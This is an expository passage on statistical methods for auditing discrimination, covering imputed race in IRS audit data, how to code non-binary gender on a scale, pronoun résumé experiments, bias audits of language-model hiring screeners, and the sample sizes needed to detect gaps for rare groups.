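An auditor who believes neither condition holds can still use both estimators, provided the two covariances have the same sign. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (*The Quarterly Journal of Economics*) to find out whether the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers more often than others. They had data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited 780,627, excluding research audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first names, surnames and small census areas. The average was 12.2%, the same as the Black share of the population.

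Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both covariances to be positive. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried people may face more audits because of the rules for claiming children. Black taxpayers would then face more audits than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, which would make the weighted gap too small. Black Americans with more distinctively Black names also tend to be poorer, and at some income levels poorer people face more audits. Audit rates would then rise with the probability even among Black taxpayers, which would make the slope too large.

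To check, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that include self-reported race. Both covariances were positive, so the weighted gap should be a lower bound and the slope an upper bound. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher the estimated audit rate was for Black taxpayers. The earned income tax credit (EITC) is a benefit for working people on low and middle incomes.

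| Taxpayers | Weighted gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Claiming the EITC | 1.95 | 2.89 |
| Not claiming the EITC | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Among all taxpayers, the weighted estimator gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, and the slope implies about 1.7% and 0.36%. The IRS thus audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although its selection process does not use race. Elzayn and colleagues attribute much of the gap among EITC claimants to the IRS's decision to look for wrongly claimed credits instead of the largest amounts of unpaid tax.

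The upper bound is doubtful for people who did not claim the credit. It depends on the sign of a covariance that the North Carolina data did not establish for this group, and among the matched taxpayers in the group, the true gap was slightly larger than the slope. The covariance signs also come from registered voters in one state, though voter records from six other states gave similar results.

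Without the assumption about signs, bounds that allow every relation between race and audits consistent with the data could not show which group the IRS audited more often. Better probabilities also narrow the range. When Elzayn and colleagues used only addresses instead of names and addresses, the range widened to between 0.70 and 1.74 points. The weighted gap fell from 60% of the slope to 40%, because addresses alone capture less of the variation in race.

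### Errors in the probabilities

Surnames can violate the slope's condition even when addresses do not. Most married women in the United States take their husband's surname, so an Asian woman who marries a white man may be assigned a low probability of being Asian. Dasanaike (2026) examined this in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, using voter files from six states that record race and cover more than 38 million voters. A method that also uses first names classified 65% of Asian men correctly, but only 55% of Asian women. Some North Carolina women had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who had the same new surname. Among the Asian women in this group, using the earlier surname raised the share classified correctly from 13.5% to 40.1%.

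These errors would matter less if the women concerned resembled other women of their race. Dasanaike found that they differ politically, so surname and party remain related within a racial group. The resulting bias in a weighted estimate is approximately

m(1 − m)(a − a′) / (m a′ + (1 − m) a) × δ,

where m is the share of the group's women with a husband's surname from another group, a′ is their average probability of belonging to their own group, a is the average for the other women, and δ is the difference in outcomes between the other women and them. If m is 13%, a is 0.6, a′ is 0.1 and the outcomes differ by 10 points, the estimate is off by about one point.

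BIRDiE does not solve this problem, because it also requires surname to be unrelated to the outcome. It nearly doubled the apparent gap between Asian women's and men's support for the two main parties. Replacing married surnames with maiden names, or ignoring them, removed much of the bias. A loan auditor would face the same problem if women who marry outside their group differ in income or credit history.

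Some estimates of race use features that affect the outcome directly. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) predicts race in the Adult data from features including occupation and capital income, then uses the probabilities to estimate racial differences in high earnings. For the combination of racial differences that the probabilities identify best, the estimate was 0.034, with a standard error of 0.017, close to the 0.028 obtained from recorded race. But the paper warns that such agreement is not guaranteed, because occupation affects income regardless of race.

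Using many features helps when training a fair classifier. Chen and colleagues note that the weighted estimator is exact if the probability is based on every feature that determines the decision, because race then makes no further difference to the decision among people with identical features. A fairret penalty for demographic parity would therefore target the right quantity if the model supplying S is calibrated and uses every feature the classifier uses.

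*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* infers the sensitive attribute from the features, without any recorded labels. It fits a statistical model that divides people into clusters and treats the probability of belonging to each cluster as the attribute. This avoids asking anyone about race or gender, but the clusters may reflect some other difference, such as education. In that case, removing the association with the clusters would leave the racial or gender gap largely unchanged.

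*ℓBISG* (2026), which estimates race from lists of names for each group, stresses that calibration is essential whichever assumption the analyst makes about outcomes. Suppose the probabilities have the right average but lie twice as far from it as they should. The covariance with the decisions doubles and the variance of S quadruples, so the slope halves and the weighted gap doubles. Errors of this size in the probabilities behind the tax estimates would put the supposed lower bound above the upper one. An auditor can detect such errors with a sample of people whose race is known. Elzayn and colleagues used such a sample to adjust their probabilities, which gave a range of 0.77 to 1.62 points.

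### The spacing of the scale

If S is a degree, there may be no such sample to show that the numbers lie too far apart or too close together. Nothing about a non-binary person establishes that they are exactly halfway between a man and a woman, and a questionnaire with different answers might place them elsewhere. At the bank with 450 men and 450 women, recoding the middle from 0.5 to 0.25 gives

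(20 × 0.25 + 270) / (100 × 0.25 + 450) = 275 / 475 = 57.9%.

The overall approval rate is still 56%, so the bank now seems to favour women. Recoding the middle group as 0.75 gives a weighted rate of 54.3%, so the bank seems to disadvantage women. The order of the three groups and all 1,000 decisions are the same in each case.

The bank could bring the covariance to almost zero by refusing 17 more women in the first case or 17 more men in the second, but neither change would help the non-binary applicants.

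A bank that chose the spacing itself could exploit this. When both ends of the scale have the same positive rate, the covariance is zero if the number for the middle equals the average degree of everyone else. With 650 men and 250 women, that average is 250 / 900, or about 0.28. The bank that seemed to disadvantage women when the middle was 0.5 would have a covariance of zero if it used this number instead.

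Covariance treats the distances between degrees as meaningful. This is reasonable for age in years, and calibration fixes the distances if the sensitive attribute S is a probability. It is harder to defend for a self-rating, since the step from 3 to 4 on a questionnaire need not equal the step from 5 to 6. If the positive rate only rises or only falls as the degree increases, changing the spacing cannot reverse the sign of the covariance. An auditor can therefore repeat the calculation with several spacings that keep the same order, and distrust any conclusion about direction that changes between them.

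Maximal correlation ignores the spacing, so at the bank it stays at 0.24. But this is a weakness when S is a probability, because the numbers link S to the hidden group. If the 100 applicants in the middle are women and men with ambiguous names, and the bank approves 10 of each, women and men have equal approval rates, but the maximal correlation with S is still 0.24.

The measure can also be too low. For the lender that approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group in both neighbourhoods, the maximal correlation is 0.40 between decisions and true group but 0.16 between decisions and the probabilities. The slope recovers the 40-point gap exactly.

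## Whether people in the middle are treated differently, and whether data can show it

The dispute over linear measures matters most in practice if outcomes dip or peak at intermediate degrees. If they mostly rise or fall along the scale, covariance will detect the disparity. To show a dip, a study has to find that people in the middle do worse than people at both ends. A comparison with only one end can't distinguish a dip from a steady trend.

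### Job applications with different pronouns

In a résumé audit, researchers send fictitious applications to real employers and randomly vary one feature, such as the applicant's name. *Taryn versus Taryn (she/her) versus Taryn (they/them)* (Eames, 2024) reports the first large audit of pronouns. Between May and October 2023, Eames and assistants sent two résumés in response to each of 3,985 job advertisements in six American cities, covering 15 occupations, including cashier, cook and truck driver. One résumé listed no pronouns, and the other listed either "they/them" or the pronouns that matched the applicant's first name. The table shows how often employers offered an interview or asked the applicant to contact them.

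| First name | No pronouns | he/him or she/her | they/them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 30.7% | 29.1% | 25.3% |
| Female | 31.9% | 29.7% | 26.3% |
| All | 31.3% | 29.4% | 25.8% |

Applicants who listed "they/them" did worse than those who listed "he/him" or "she/her". They trailed those two groups combined by 3.6 percentage points, a gap that is statistically significant at the 5% level. They trailed applicants who listed no pronouns by 5.5 points, but part of that gap may come from employers who dislike seeing any pronouns on a résumé. Eames describes an earlier test by Business.com that compared "they/them" only with no pronouns, so it could not separate a dislike of "they/them" from a dislike of listed pronouns in general.

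An analyst could place "he/him" at 0, "they/them" at 0.5 and "she/her" at 1. Among the résumés with pronouns, the response rate weighted by this degree is 27.1%, so a linear measure would show almost no disparity from the overall rate of 27.0%. Weighting by the column S(1 − S) would give the middle group's true rate, 25.8%.

Eames recorded three categories and placed nobody at 0.5. A linear measure would miss the harm in this experiment only if non-binary people were coded as 0.5. An analyst who treats them as a separate group can compare the three groups' rates directly.

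Some evidence also counts against the coding. Eames (2025), in *How Does the Intersection of Sex and Nonbinary Gender Identity Affect Hiring*, reports that employers in male-dominated occupations penalised non-binary applicants with female names, and that the reverse happened in female-dominated ones. The same patterns appear for women and men. Employers thus seem to react to both the applicant's apparent sex and the non-binary identity, and one number cannot represent both. Coding non-binary applicants with male names as 0.25 and those with female names as 0.75 would not fix the linear measure, because the weighted rate would still be only 27.3%.

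The gap may be larger or smaller in other settings. All the fictitious applicants were 24 years old, and the jobs required little education. The three states in the experiment prohibit hiring discrimination based on gender identity, so Eames suspects that the national gap is larger.

People in the middle may typically face a smaller disadvantage outside hiring, or none. In *Measuring Discrimination Against Non-Binary Individuals in Career-Related Help Requests*, Kealoha, Kirgios and Chang (2024) found reply rates of 25.9% for people who listed no pronouns, 27.2% for "he/him" and 25.3% for "they/them". The differences were not statistically significant. Their poster gives no rate for "she/her", so even a large gap would not have shown that people in the middle are treated worse than people at both ends.

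### Language models as recruiters

Employers increasingly use language models to screen applicants, and researchers have audited these models for bias. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) combined 120 real résumés with 25 gender-neutral names and added "he/him", "she/her" or "they/them" to each name. They asked seven models from 2023 or early 2024 whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was, and what salary to offer.

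The models did not consistently treat non-binary candidates worse than both men and women. Across all models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés, but non-binary candidates had no consistent advantage or disadvantage compared with men. The models generally rated non-binary candidates' qualifications highest, which is a peak in the middle. Two models consistently offered non-binary candidates less pay than men, and three offered them more.

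The summary score in this audit is hard to interpret. For each pair of genders, Gerszberg and colleagues subtract the p-value from 1. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if gender made no difference. A fair model's p-values would be spread between 0 and 1, not near 1 as Gerszberg and colleagues expect. Any real difference, however small, would also push the score up as the sample grew.

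Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Team*, found a much clearer pattern. They divided 1,000 GitHub profiles of real software developers into 100 groups of ten and asked three language models to choose six people from each. The table shows the odds of selection relative to developers who listed "he/him", after adjusting for country and for features of the biography, such as its length and the technologies it mentions.

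| Model | they/them | she/they | she/her |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.04 | 2.89 | 1.05 |

If a developer with "he/him" has a 60% chance of selection, an odds ratio of 0.04 means a chance of about 6% for an otherwise similar developer with "they/them". The odds for "they/them" were also far below those for "she/her" in all three models. Developers who listed "she/they" or "he/they" did much better than those who listed only "they/them". On a scale from "he/him" through the mixed pronouns to "she/her", there would be a narrow dip at "they/them", the midpoint, and a smooth curve would underestimate it.

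This audit is weaker evidence of cause than a résumé experiment, because the profiles were not identical. Developers who list "they/them" may write different biographies in ways the adjustment does not capture. Parziale and colleagues also ran each group ten times per model, which adds decisions without adding people, so their analysis probably understates the uncertainty. The experiment by Gerszberg and colleagues avoids the first problem, and its results do not show a general dip. Newer models have since replaced those used in both audits.

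Much larger audits leave out people in the middle. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 models for gender bias, using more than 24,000 pairs of applications for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.9 points, while the newer models favoured women or showed no gap. Samples this large could also reveal very small differences for non-binary applicants, but the audit compared only male and female candidates.

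*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) likewise compared men and women. In a further experiment with 22 models, Rozado added "he/him" or "she/her" to some candidates' names, and the models chose these candidates over those without pronouns 53% of the time. If any mention of pronouns improves a candidate's chances, comparing "they/them" with no pronouns could make a penalty for non-binary candidates look smaller than it is. Comparing "they/them" with "he/him" and "she/her" avoids this problem.

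### Age and skin tone

The best evidence on age shows treatment changing in only one direction as people get older. For *The effect of age and gender on labor demand*, Carlsson and Eriksson (2017) sent 6,066 fictitious applications to 2,022 Swedish employers in seven occupations. They randomly assigned each applicant an age between 35 and 70, whereas earlier experiments had compared two or three age groups.

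Positive responses fell by about half a percentage point per year of age, from an average of only 8.7%. But the decline was not even:

| Change in age group | Fall in response rate, all applicants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 35–43 to 44–52 | 7.6 points | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| From 44–52 to 53–61 | 3.5 points | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| From 53–61 to 62–70 | 2.8 points | 3.2 | 2.0 |

A straight line would mean a fall of about 4.3 points at each step. Carlsson and Eriksson rejected the hypothesis that the three falls were equal (p = 0.003). According to The Local's *Age discrimination begins at 40 for job-seekers in Sweden* (2019), the early decline was unexpected, and Carlsson told the news agency TT that the researchers had expected a breaking point at 55.

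Covariance would detect this disadvantage because the response rate falls throughout the age range tested, though it would understate how much applicants lose in their forties. The experiment provides no evidence about people under 35. If employers also avoid very young applicants, response rates would rise and then fall with age, and covariance could miss part of that pattern.

The skin-tone evidence comes from an image classifier, not from employers. Shilova and colleagues also found that the decline ran in one direction as skin became darker. Dividing the scale into six groups cannot show whether the decline is smooth or has steps, because the group averages look like steps either way. When they added hue, a second disadvantaged group appeared, which suggests that a single scale from light to dark can be too simple.

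### How many people a test needs

Audits of real decisions face a further difficulty, which is that few people may be in the middle. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a gap that really exists. To detect a given gap between the middle group's positive rate and the overall rate r, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × r(1 − r) / gap²

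people in the middle. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The formula treats the overall rate as known, which is reasonable when nearly everyone else contributes to it.

For an overall rate of 50% and a gap of 10 points, n is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196. If 1% of applicants are in the middle, the auditor needs about 19,600 records. The share of people in the middle depends heavily on age. Eames cites a Pew survey in which 3.0% of Americans aged 18 to 29 identified as non-binary, compared with 0.1% of those aged 50 or over.

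| Gap | People in the middle | Records if 3% are in the middle | Records if 1% are | Records if 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 49 | 1,600 | 4,900 | 49,000 |
| 10 points | 196 | 6,500 | 19,600 | 196,000 |
| 5 points | 784 | 26,100 | 78,400 | 784,000 |

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times the sample. To detect a gap of 3.6 points from a rate of 29.4%, as in Eames's experiment, a study would need about 1,260 people in the middle, or 126,000 applications if they were 1% of applicants.

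Using a self-rating in place of a category can make a gap even harder to detect. Suppose 10% of applicants rate themselves at the midpoint, a tenth of these are non-binary, and only the non-binary applicants face a 10-point gap. The average gap at the midpoint is then 1 point. Detecting it requires about 19,600 people at the midpoint, or 196,000 applicants. That is ten times as many as the bank would need if it had asked who was non-binary.

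A straight-line trend is much easier to detect, because everyone along the scale contributes to the estimate. Before their experiment, Carlsson and Eriksson calculated that 400 applications would be enough to detect a fall in the response rate of five points per decade of age with more than 90% power, if the average rate was 10%. Repeating the test for women and men in each of the seven occupations required at least 5,600 applications, and they planned for about 6,000. Even so, curvature was harder to establish. Among men, who accounted for about half of the applications, the estimated falls also became smaller with age, but they could not reject a constant decline (p = 0.105).

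### Why a null result is weak evidence

Suppose a bank receives 4,000 applications a year, 40 of them from non-binary people, and approves half of all applicants. If its true approval rate for non-binary applicants is 10 percentage points lower, an annual audit has less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the gap.

If the bank approves exactly 20 of the 40 non-binary applicants, the estimated gap is zero, but the 95% confidence interval for their approval rate runs from about 35% to 65%, so the data are compatible with a disadvantage of about 15 points. If the true gap is zero, the bank would need decisions on about 860 non-binary applicants to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of 5 points or more in either direction.

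Audits with small samples also overestimate the gaps they detect. With 40 people, an observed gap must be about 15 points or more to be statistically significant, so any audit that correctly detects the 10-point gap overestimates it by at least half.

Estimates for rare categories can be too imprecise to show either that people are treated differently or that they are not. Parziale and colleagues estimated that, for GPT-4o-mini, the odds for developers who listed "she/her/they/them" were about 25 million times the odds for those who listed "he/him", with a confidence interval from zero to infinity.

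### Targeted and general tests

A targeted test compares people in the middle with everyone else, while a general test of independence checks for any difference between degrees. For yes-or-no decisions, the usual statistic for the general test, chi-squared, equals the number of people multiplied by the square of the maximal correlation in the sample. Chance alone raises this correlation when the scale has many degrees, so chi-squared has to be larger to count as significant.

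The table assumes an overall rate of 50% and a 10-point dip at the midpoint that affects 1% of people. The rates at all other degrees are equal, and the average degree is 0.5.

| Test | Approximate records for 80% power |
|---|---|
| The midpoint against everyone else | 19,600 |
| Any difference among 3 degrees | 24,000 |
| Any difference among 7 degrees | 34,000 |
| Any difference among 101 degrees | 100,000 |
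| Covariance | No number is enough |

With three degrees, the general test needs few extra records and can also detect a gap between women and men. With 101 degrees, it needs about five times as many records as the targeted test, but the targeted test does not help if the dip is elsewhere, such as at 0.25. The last row shows that a larger sample does not help covariance detect the dip, because the true covariance is zero and more records only make the estimate more precise.

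### Pooling data

An auditor can get data on more people in the middle by combining years, branches or companies. Eames's results show how much this can help. In all 15 occupations, applicants who listed "they/them" received fewer positive responses than those who listed no pronouns, but the difference was significant at the 5% level only in retail sales. The largest gap, 11.4 points for bakers, was not significant, with only 66 résumés listing "they/them". If pronouns made no difference, the chance of all 15 gaps going in this direction would be about 1 in 33,000.

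Pooling can also make a gap appear where none exists. Suppose one bank approves 60% of its 1,000 applicants and another approves 30% of its 1,000. Each approves non-binary applicants at the same rate as everyone else, but the first has 10 non-binary applicants and the second has 30. Together, the banks approve 45% of all applicants but only 15 of the 40 non-binary ones, or 37.5%. The auditor should therefore calculate the gap within each bank and then average the gaps.

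Even a correctly pooled average can hide differences. In Eames's experiment, the gap between "they/them" and no pronouns was 2.4 points in Denver and 9.1 points in Colorado Springs. Across all six cities, the gap was larger in Republican areas than in Democratic ones.

Pooling neighbouring degrees or similar categories can also hide differences in treatment. Combining everyone whose pronouns include "they" would have given Parziale and colleagues a larger middle group, but it would have mixed developers the models rarely chose with developers the models chose about as often as anyone else.

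### Oversampling

Oversampling means including more people from a rare group than its share of the population. This is easy in résumé audits because the researchers invent the applicants. Eames put "they/them" on 2,695 of 7,970 résumés, about a third. If only 1% of the résumés had listed these pronouns, Eames would have needed 269,500 résumés to reach the same number.

The other groups must also be large enough. Eames listed "he/him" or "she/her" on only 1,290 résumés, and comparing these with the "they/them" résumés gave a standard error of 1.5 points. An experiment with that standard error has 80% power only for gaps of about 4.2 points or more, so a repeat of the experiment could easily miss a true gap of 3.6 points.

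Auditors of language models can generate applications even more easily, as the Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index does with sentences. But more copies of the same few résumés only improve the estimate for those résumés, so a convincing audit needs many different ones.

Oversampling non-binary applicants helps when a bank has to collect more information, for example by having staff reread applications to judge whether each refusal was justified. Out of 19,600 files, staff could reread all 196 from non-binary applicants and 800 of the others. The margin of error for the gap between the two groups would be only about 11% wider than if they reread every file. Oversampling doesn't help if the bank already has all the data it needs, such as every applicant's gender and decision, because there are no more applicants to add.

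The auditor then has to correct for the selection before calculating an overall rate, by weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of selection. In Eames's experiment, applicants with "they/them" make up two thirds of those with pronouns, so they pull the overall rate down to 27.0%, only 1.2 points above their own rate. If they were 1% of applicants, the overall rate would be about 29.4% and the gap 3.6 points.
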